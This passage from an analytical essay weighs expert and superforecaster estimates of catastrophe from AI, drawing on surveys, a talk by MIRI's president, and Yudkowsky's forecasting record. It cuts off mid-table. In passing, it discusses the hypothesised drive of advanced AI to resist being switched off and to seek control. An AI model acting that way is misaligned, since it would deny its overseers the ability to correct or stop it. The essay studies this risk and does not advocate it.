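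The discount applies to every group in the comparison. Nobody knows the right ρ for any of them, because measuring people's errors would require knowing the correct probability of an AI catastrophe. But the formula still shows that headcount matters little once ρ is well above zero.

| Group | People | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 11 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
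| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| XPT superforecasters | 88 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Machine-learning researchers, 2024 | 1,489 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Superforecasters tend to start from how often something has happened before, assume that the world changes slowly, and compare notes with each other. These habits work well for questions about next year's elections, but if they lead to errors about a technology with no precedent, all 88 superforecasters will err in the same direction. Participants in the XPT also had the same reading material, in which FRI listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. One participant thought many people had treated the published estimates of 5% to 10% as the extreme view and had not wanted to go higher.

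Machine-learning researchers work in many countries and mostly don't know each other, so their errors may correlate less than those of a close-knit community. But they have similar training, attend the same conferences and read the same news about AI. Experienced researchers may also be used to systems that fail in mundane ways, which could lead the whole profession to underrate a new danger. The formula accounts only for how independent the answers are, not for how much thought went into them, and many of the researchers had thought very little about the question.

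Adding a second group with different sources helps much more than adding members to the first. If errors within each community have a correlation of 0.8, forty people from one community are worth about 1.2 independent opinions, while twenty from each of two communities whose errors are unrelated are worth about 2.5. For someone who already knows what most safety researchers think, a few careful estimates from people who came to the question in a different way would be more useful than another survey of the field.

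### What if they agree because they are right?

Members of these communities can reply that shared reasons are sometimes good reasons. Nearly all chemists learned from similar textbooks that lead is poisonous, and it would be a mistake to attribute their agreement to membership in the chemistry community. People who have studied a question carefully ought to agree more than people who haven't. On this view, safety researchers give higher estimates than superforecasters because they understand the problem better, which is also why they sought each other out.

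This is consistent with the formula, which describes correlated errors, because people who agree because they are right have no error to share. The formula implies only that the twentieth person to accept an argument adds little evidence beyond the first. Chemists' agreement about lead is convincing because many of them could have exposed a mistake by experiment, and patients and animals provided evidence that did not depend on the textbook. Nobody can run such an experiment for an AI catastrophe, so an outsider has to examine more closely whether members test each other's reasoning or merely repeat it.

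Soares's review of Carlsmith's report is some evidence that community members test the arguments for AI risk. The two men knew the same arguments and belonged to the same community, yet the odds they gave differed by a factor of about 60. This suggests that they formed their estimates independently, but it also means that a good understanding of the arguments can't justify both numbers. If it leads to Soares's near-certainty, then Carlsmith, Ord and most of the safety researchers in these surveys have failed to understand the arguments.

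## Does exposure to the arguments explain the gaps?

Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters may give lower estimates than MIRI because they have never properly considered its arguments. This explanation is more favorable to MIRI than one based on community membership, since it implies that many critics would be persuaded if they read more.

The claim is that learning the arguments would by itself lead people outside MIRI's circle to give much higher estimates. If so, people who know the arguments better should be more worried, and people's estimates should rise after they hear the arguments. Those who know them well should also give similar estimates, close to MIRI's, wherever they work. The last prediction matters most to MIRI's case, because the other two could hold even if well-informed people settled at 20%.

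### Are people who know the arguments more worried?

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey that asked 111 AI experts how well they knew a list of technical terms. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. MIRI relies on this idea when it argues that most goals an AI might acquire are incompatible with human survival.

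| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in machine-learning theory | 43% |
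| Markov random fields, a type of statistical model | 41% |

According to Field's abstract, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.

A vocabulary quiz probably understates what these experts know, because people can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is very close to instrumental convergence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% of the sample accepted the idea while barely knowing the term. More than 40% were also unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, though most of them work in machine learning.

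Still, the respondents who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

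Even this may come from a handful of people. About 9% of Field's respondents were safety researchers, and most of these had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. A small group that differs from everyone else on two measures will produce a correlation between them even if they are unrelated within each group:

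r = p(1 − p) × D₁ × D₂ / (s₁ × s₂)

Here p is the small group's share of the sample, D₁ and D₂ are the differences between its averages and everyone else's, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two measures. For the statement about overstated risks, Field's figures give a difference of about −1.7 and a standard deviation of 1.19. Suppose that the safety researchers scored 2.5 points higher than the others on familiarity, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3. Then:

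r = 0.09 × 0.91 × 2.5 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.22

On those assumptions, about ten people, mostly from one fellowship, could account for nearly all of the correlation. The survey would then show only that safety researchers know their field's terms and worry about AI.

The AI Impacts survey is less vulnerable to this problem because it is much larger. In the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject were more concerned about an extremely bad outcome than those who had thought little about it. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in early 2022 and presented some of the arguments for concern. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to sympathize. A little under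 two-thirds of the interviewees who had heard of alignment accepted the argument that it is a dangerous problem, compared with just over half of those who had not.

So the first prediction holds, but the same pattern would appear if worry led people to read about AI safety, as Grace and colleagues note about their own result. Imagine that 100 of 1,000 researchers already put the risk at 40% and the other 900 put it at 5%. If 60% of the worried ones and 10% of the rest then read about AI safety, the readers will average 19% and the non-readers less than 7%. The readers will look almost three times as worried, even though the reading changed nobody's mind. Likewise, a researcher who finds the first article silly is unlikely to read a second and learn what instrumental convergence means.

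Skeptics can also argue that high estimates might come from ignorance of how engineers build and test these systems. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew somewhat less than other respondents about the harder machine-learning concepts. The correlations alone give no reason to prefer this explanation to the one that attributes low estimates to ignorance of safety research, or the reverse.

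### What did a short reading change?

In the same survey, Field avoided this problem by randomly assigning each participant one of four passages to read. Participants rated the same nine statements about AI before and after reading. One passage was a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. Another was from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. A third was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about several technologies. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI, served as a baseline because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

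Participants became very slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They reacted similarly to passages as different as Aschenbrenner's story and the *WIRED* article, though they found Russell's passage the most convincing.

This is weak evidence against the exposure hypothesis. The passages took less than five minutes to read, and none was MIRI's own case. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, a comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.7 points or more, so the survey could easily have missed a smaller effect that mattered.

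The written comments better explain why people didn't change their views. One participant objected that the passage extrapolated "naively from a graph", and that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest possible length. Another complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" without evidence. These readers understood the passage's claims and thought they were badly argued.

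Field nevertheless concludes that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The survey's correlations are compatible with that conclusion, but its experiment does not support it, and only the experiment could have shown that reading changes minds. The experiment appears to be the only randomized test of this kind on AI experts.

### What did a talk by MIRI's president change?

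An evening event at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who put counterarguments to him, and took audience questions for 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

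Attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its range, the median rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median overstates the change because it could only move from one midpoint to the next, which was 20 points higher. 61% of people chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and six moved down.

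| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The talk changed newcomers' views most. Of the ten self-described experts, two became less worried and none became more worried. Two people are too few to show a trend, but Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. One counterargument was that language models may interpret human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

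Before the event, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who didn't. This is only weak evidence against the first prediction, because people who had never heard the arguments and weren't worried about AI had little reason to attend a talk on why it would kill everyone. The newcomers who came were probably more worried than most people new to the arguments, which would hide any link between familiarity and concern in the wider population.

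The same self-selection limits what we can infer about skeptics from the rise. The audience started at a mean of 50.5%, so the study shows how sympathetic people respond, and a machine-learning researcher who starts at 5% might react quite differently. The study also had no comparison group. Although the poll was anonymous, people who had just spent an hour with a speaker may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them. Kestin and Soares calculate that the pattern of rises and falls is 3,734 times as likely if the event pushed people upward as it would be if rises and falls were equally likely. That rules out chance, but it doesn't show whether people were persuaded or gave higher answers out of politeness.

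Two features of the questionnaire also make the results harder to interpret. Respondents reported their prior familiarity only after the event, so those who found the arguments striking may have decided that they had known little before, which alone could produce some of the pattern in the table. For the main question, respondents also had to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This rules out a ban, so the answers are closer to the conditional claim in MIRI's book than to ordinary estimates of AI risk. The wording was the same both times, so it can't have caused the rise by itself, but the talk may have changed what people thought unimpeded development would look like.

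Soares also had an interest in the result because he was the speaker, a co-author of the study and MIRI's president. In the study's favor, he and Kestin published the table of results by familiarity, which shows that the people who knew most were the least moved.

The effect is modest even at face value. The newcomers started near 50%, like the other groups, so a rise of 12 points multiplied their odds by about 1.6. If the talk did the same for a machine-learning researcher at the 2024 median of 10%, their estimate would rise to about 15%. Reaching Soares's 77% would require multiplying the odds by 30. Nobody followed up with the Harvard audience to see whether the change lasted.

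### What did machine-learning researchers object to?

Gates's interviews come closer to testing people who had not sought out the subject. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 of the 97 researchers were chosen at random from those who had submitted papers to two leading conferences in 2021. The invitation asked for views on the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety. But very few people replied, and Gates thinks this biased the sample toward friendly people.

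Gates put two arguments to the researchers in conversations of 40 to 60 minutes. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. At some point in the conversation, 55 interviewees accepted the first argument and 55 accepted the second. Thirty of those who accepted the first had never heard of AI alignment. Many researchers therefore found the field's basic claim reasonable without long exposure to its literature.

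Some of those who disagreed expected researchers to solve alignment in the ordinary course of building AI, or thought testing would catch problems before anyone released a system. Others said designers wouldn't give a system the kind of objective that leads to trouble, that people or other AI systems would supervise it, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Some pointed out that humans are badly aligned with each other too. Seventeen considered misuse a bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

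Most of these are predictions about what developers will do, and Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagree with Soares on that point. MIRI has replies to them, such as its argument that developers get no second try, so a defender of the exposure hypothesis can say that Gates's interviewees had heard only the start of the argument. That is a reasonable reply, but it changes the hypothesis. If people also need to hear the replies, a low estimate from someone who has heard only the basic case no longer counts against the hypothesis, which should instead be tested on people who have heard several rounds of objections and replies. FRI's skeptics had spent eight weeks on the subject, and their median estimate barely moved.

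Some interviewees changed their minds during the conversation. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never happen, and nine of them also gave a period in which it might. Gates checked four of the nine, and all four had said "never" first. Gates recorded 58 people's answers to a question about whether they had changed their mind on anything, and 24 said yes. That share overstates the rate for the whole sample, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds.

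Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new in their work. People who reported changing their minds during the interview were much more likely to report a lasting effect (correlation 0.49).

These figures are impressive for a single conversation, but Gates didn't ask in which direction beliefs had changed. A researcher could answer yes because the interview had made AI risk seem more serious, or because it had clarified why they disagreed. Among people who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Gates also never asked for a probability of catastrophe before and after, so we can't tell from the interviews how far anyone moved toward MIRI's estimate.

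### Why might a second hearing do less than the first?

Under Bayes' rule, an argument should change your estimate once. Someone who hears for the first time that an AI might resist being switched off may reasonably double their odds of disaster, but hearing it again should change nothing because they have already taken it into account. At Harvard, people new to the arguments changed their estimates more than people who already knew them, as one would expect of reasonable people however strong or weak the arguments are.

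The order of exposure also matters. Newcomers usually hear the case for alarm before the best objections to it, particularly at an event about a book on human extinction. If the objections are good, newcomers' estimates should rise at first and then fall back. After the Harvard event, people who had already known more about the subject tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25). That is consistent with this pattern, but only a survey of the same people months later could show whether their estimates fall.

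Stubbornness would also flatten the curve. Field suggests that people may be defensive and find it hard to revise their beliefs. A skeptic who has publicly dismissed AI risk has something to lose by conceding, as does a safety researcher whose career depends on the risk. Both would look like people who had already absorbed the argument.

Machine-learning researchers as a group have had some initial exposure to the arguments. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016, and the mean for extinction or disempowerment rose only slightly in the next survey. If unfamiliarity with the arguments had been keeping estimates low, the publicity in 2023 should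 have raised them noticeably.

The same researchers changed their minds a great deal about timing. Portfolio reports that in the 2022 wave they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 wave and 2042 in the 2024 wave. In Gates's interviews, which took place before ChatGPT, 22% of interviewees thought AGI would never arrive. Researchers most likely changed their minds because they saw what the new systems could do. Few of them seem to have concluded that catastrophe was also much more likely, even though an earlier arrival leaves less time to solve alignment.

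### Do well-informed people agree with each other?

Disagreement among people who plainly know the arguments is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the exposure hypothesis. Field gives the example of Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who puts it at effectively zero. Both have argued about the risk in public. Soares and Carlsmith still disagreed widely after reading each other's work closely, and so did Samotsvety's forecasters after discussing Carlsmith's report for weeks.

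Some prominent skeptics seem to have a different argument in mind from MIRI's. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who dismisses existential risk from AI. One of his premises is that the case for doom contradicts itself, because it requires a system capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind obedience to a rule would derail it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the system they fear understands what people want but has other goals. Knowing their argument better might change Andreessen's mind on this point.

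It would not change his other premises. He regards claims without testable predictions as closer to religion than science, and holds that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof. Someone can understand every step of MIRI's case and still apply those standards. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates warns people trying to persuade researchers that some will be much more sympathetic to safety arguments than others, and that what persuades an effective altruist may not persuade someone with different values.

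MIRI's supporters could still say that Carlsmith, LeCun and the rest haven't fully understood the arguments, and that may be true of any one of them. But if agreement is the only accepted sign of understanding, no informed skeptic could count as evidence against the hypothesis. Researchers could avoid this problem by measuring understanding separately, for example by having skeptics write out MIRI's case and asking MIRI's staff to grade it without knowing who wrote it. FRI ran a weaker test in 2023 when it compared the two sides' lists of best arguments. The lists matched well even though the two sides' estimates did not.

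Lack of exposure could plausibly explain why a researcher who has never considered the question says 2% when better-informed colleagues say 10% or 20%. It can't explain why Soares is so much more worried than Carlsmith, who wrote one of the most detailed versions of the argument.

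## Whose forecasts about AI have been more accurate?

Track records on AI could help someone who can't judge the arguments decide which group to trust. The usual way to check forecasters is to set a deadline and wait, but Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that this doesn't work well for forecasts that everyone will die. The remaining evidence is indirect: test scores, prices, some dated predictions by Yudkowsky, and one mathematics competition.

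### The XPT forecasts with known answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores forecasts on the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. FRI counts 172 questions in all, presumably because it counts each date within the 59 main questions separately.

Three of the AI questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for school students. This happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

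| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Together, the four results probably favor the experts by a factor much closer to the 2 to 4 from a single result than to 65, the approximate product of all four ratios. Multiplying the ratios would be valid only if the results were independent, and they aren't, because the same general improvement in language models probably contributed to all of them.

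Outside AI, superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The experts may have understood AI better, but the results would be the same if specialists generally expect their own subject to move fast.

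The Forecasting Research Institute found that over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that is not statistically significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A test like this rewards people for assuming that the world will carry on as before. Skeptics give the same assumption as one of the main reasons for their low estimates of AI risk, and the test doesn't show whether it will hold for a technology with no precedent.

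The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of several risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This weakens a common argument for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates, that superforecasters are good at forecasting, but it doesn't support the high estimates either. However, 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which pulls any correlation toward zero, so a modest link could still exist.

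Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts in a survey were mostly close to that year's benchmark results. The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

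### Have the forecasters changed their estimates?

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has surveyed a new group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* describes this three-year survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One question asked panelists to predict the panel's own later judgment. Readers found an error in how FRI first reported that question, and FRI corrected it.

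The panel's superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI more than its experts have. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by Nate Silver where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who responded both times. The superforecasters' mean rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between them by more than half.

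Superforecasters now expect slightly faster AI progress than experts do. Assuming that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the median superforecaster expects this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030. Both groups' median forecasts for the longest task AI would complete at that reliability by the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours. By May, METR had already measured just over three hours for one model.

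Importance on Silver's scale includes benefits, so this doesn't mean that the superforecasters have become more afraid of AI. 69.8% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists about catastrophe separately, in May and June 2026. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the experts' median probabilities that AI would lead to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

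| Median expert, AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without either assumption, the experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Hadshar reports that the XPT's AI experts answered a very similar question in 2022 with 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. Even in the rapid scenario, the 2026 experts gave slightly less than 12% by 2100. The two panels consist of different people, so individual experts may have become more worried. But after four years of surprisingly fast progress, the 2026 panel was no more worried about mass death than the XPT's. FRI's summary does not give the superforecasters' medians for this question, so it doesn't show whether they now see a greater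 risk of catastrophe.

### Yudkowsky's forecast of the Mathematical Olympiad

MIRI's leaders have made few forecasts that anyone can score. The best known came from a November 2021 discussion between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful and looked for a prediction they could check before it was too late. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance of that, and a 4% chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem.

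Christiano proposed treating Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16% and giving him one "bit" of credit if he won. The credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two men had given to what happened:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain more because he had assigned a higher probability to an outcome both men thought unlikely. Google and OpenAI announced gold-level results in 2025, and an online prediction market on the question resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

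One bit means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, if this were the only evidence. Christiano wrote beforehand that even this might be too much, because neither had thought carefully about the question. A commenter guessed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%, in which case Yudkowsky's view wasn't unusual. His forecast compares well with those in the XPT, at about twice the experts' 8.6% and seven times the superforecasters' 2.3%, though the comparison is rough because the deadlines and rules differed.

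The result was also partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that both companies' models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. Christiano had warned that over four years, one contest might happen to suit a machine. The models' failure on the sixth problem also fits his low estimate of AI's chance of solving the hardest one.

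He had said in advance that he would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI's power, from 30% to perhaps 50% if Yudkowsky won. But he also called the forecast mainly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and said it had little bearing on deeper questions about intelligence.

Yudkowsky and Christiano could not agree on a better test. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling in a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could win such a bet only when the end of the world was already close.

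### Yudkowsky's older predictions

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects earlier predictions by Yudkowsky that Garfinkel considered dramatic and overconfident, including two with dates that turned out to be wrong. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet by 2010 at the latest. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans "probably around 2008 or 2010".

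Yudkowsky's early views on how people would build AI have also proved inaccurate. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a small team that has a few deep insights, goes down to a basement and writes an AI able to reprogram itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data. Developers have since built the leading systems by training them with enormous amounts of both, so Hanson was much closer on this point. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising Cyc, an AI project that Garfinkel calls a clear dead end.

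Forecasts about the speed of takeoff are harder to score. In Yudkowsky's scenario, AI made little difference to the world until the basement team succeeded, which looks wrong. But his central claim was about what happens once an AI can make itself much more capable, and years of gradual progress before that point don't refute it. Garfinkel argues more narrowly that Yudkowsky was far more confident than his arguments allowed at the time. Those arguments included the small size of the human genome and the large gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees, neither of which shows that a small team with little computing power could suddenly transform the economy.

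| Yudkowsky's claim | Precise enough to score? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: dangerous nanotechnology by 2010 | Yes | Wrong |
| 2001: his team builds superhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Yes | Wrong |
| 2008: a small team needs insight more than computing power | Partly, as it had no date | Looks wrong so far |
| 2008: very sudden takeoff once AI can improve itself | No | Open |
| Early 2010s: roughly 50% chance of doom, as he later recalled | No | Open |
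| 2021: at least 16% for Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | Yes | It happened; better than Christiano's 8% |

A single success at 16% can't show that Yudkowsky is well calibrated, because calibration means that the things someone calls 16% likely happen about 16% of the time. His two clear failures are more than twenty years old. The table is therefore little help in judging how far to trust a forecast he makes today.

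### How much should the misses count?

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a complete survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He later added that he had used the first examples that came to mind. He also conceded that he had not properly supported his main conclusion, that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to other smart people who have spent a long time on AI risk. He still saw a bias toward dramatic predictions in Yudkowsky's record. He thought the nanotechnology case was especially relevant because Yudkowsky had worked on nanotechnology for years and because the case closely resembles what he now says about AI.

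The alignment researcher Richard Ngo replied that anyone who says new things will have a mixed record. He argued that Yudkowsky's critics look more reliable partly because they made fewer big claims, and that the field has since moved a long way toward Yudkowsky's ideas. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was original but denied that this makes his probabilities reliable. He argued that the first person to take an idea seriously may have done so because they were overconfident, and may have grown attached to the idea.

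Ngo is right about which arguments deserve attention, but Garfinkel's point matters more when the question is whether to believe 99.5% or 5%. Ngo himself called Yudkowsky "systematically overconfident". He suggested correcting for this and then giving the corrected view substantial weight. As an example, he halved a probability of 90% that Yudkowsky might hold, gave the result 30% of the weight, and gave the other 70% to researchers who would say 10%. The same recipe applied to doom, with Yudkowsky at 99.5% and everyone else at 10%, gives:

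0.3 × (0.995 / 2) + 0.7 × 0.10 ≈ 0.22

Ngo didn't propose these figures for doom, and someone else could choose different weights. But even a procedure designed by one of Yudkowsky's defenders gives about 22%, which is close to the median estimate of the 2026 summit attendees and far below Yudkowsky's own.

### Does being right about capabilities make someone right about doom?

A correct forecast supports one side of a disagreement only if the other side expected something different. Suppose Faye thinks powerful AI will kill everyone and George thinks people will control it, but both expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The medal was equally likely on both views, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

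Much of the disagreement with MIRI is about how dangerous powerful AI would be, rather than whether it will arrive. In FRI's 2023 collaboration, the skeptics gave a 90% chance to powerful AI by 2100. If the benchmark results made them certain of it, and they changed nothing else, their median estimate of catastrophe would rise by a factor of 1 / 0.9, from 0.12% to about 0.13%. The XPT's superforecasters could have raised their estimates by more, but even when they assumed AGI by 2070, their median for extinction was only 1%, well below the experts' 3%.

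The rapid scenario in FRI's panel survey comes closer to testing MIRI's claim. FRI asked experts to assume AI at least as capable as the best humans by 2030, and they still put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. Soares's estimate, assuming that dangerous systems become feasible, was about 90%, which implies odds 81 times as high. His outcome includes losing control without mass death, so the comparison isn't exact. But both estimates are conditional on very capable AI, so a gap this large must come mostly from different expectations about what would happen next.

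The superforecasters' misses could still matter indirectly, because many skeptics give low estimates on the expectation that the world will change slowly. If that expectation was wrong about benchmarks, they have some reason to trust it less for everything else, including how long people would have to correct a mistake. This is a fair argument for raising a very low estimate, but it supports near-certainty much less, since an expert who puts the risk at 10% can cite the same benchmark results as MIRI.

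Forecasts of smaller disasters might provide a more relevant track record. Philip Tetlock and FRI now have AI models forecast a range of harms, from a billion pounds of damage to the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and Harford suggests that we may learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones. The models estimate a less than 0.5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a less than 5% chance by 2050. But they learned from human writing, so their agreement with human forecasters isn't independent confirmation.

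Smaller disasters may not show which group is more accurate either, because both groups expect them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Soares expects few serious warnings before the final disaster, so a long run of contained accidents would count against him, but an absence of accidents would fit both his view and a skeptic's.

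### Are these probabilities meaningful at all?

Comparing these forecasts assumes that a number such as 10% is meaningful. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recently called 10% "not unreasonable" while admitting that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), arguing that these figures look like measurements but don't come from any tested model or method. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, a government would ask for their evidence before acting. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises FRI's panel.

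In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) illustrates the problem with a six-sided die of which only three sides have been seen, one with a star and two blank. Whether a roll shows a star depends partly on luck and partly on what is on the hidden sides. Lohn thinks the uncertainty about AI risk is mostly like the uncertainty about the hidden sides, because there is no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

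He therefore separates three quantities that a single probability combines. "Belief" is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, here 1/6, because you know of one star. "Plausibility" is whatever the evidence doesn't rule out, here 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. The difference is ignorance. If C is the certainty that a catastrophe will happen and N the certainty that it won't, Lohn calculates the probability as:

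p = C / (C + N)

For the die, this gives 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

With this formula, FRI's skeptics at 0.1% and its concerned group at 25% could have identical evidence for catastrophe:

| | Evidence for (C) | Evidence against (N) | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
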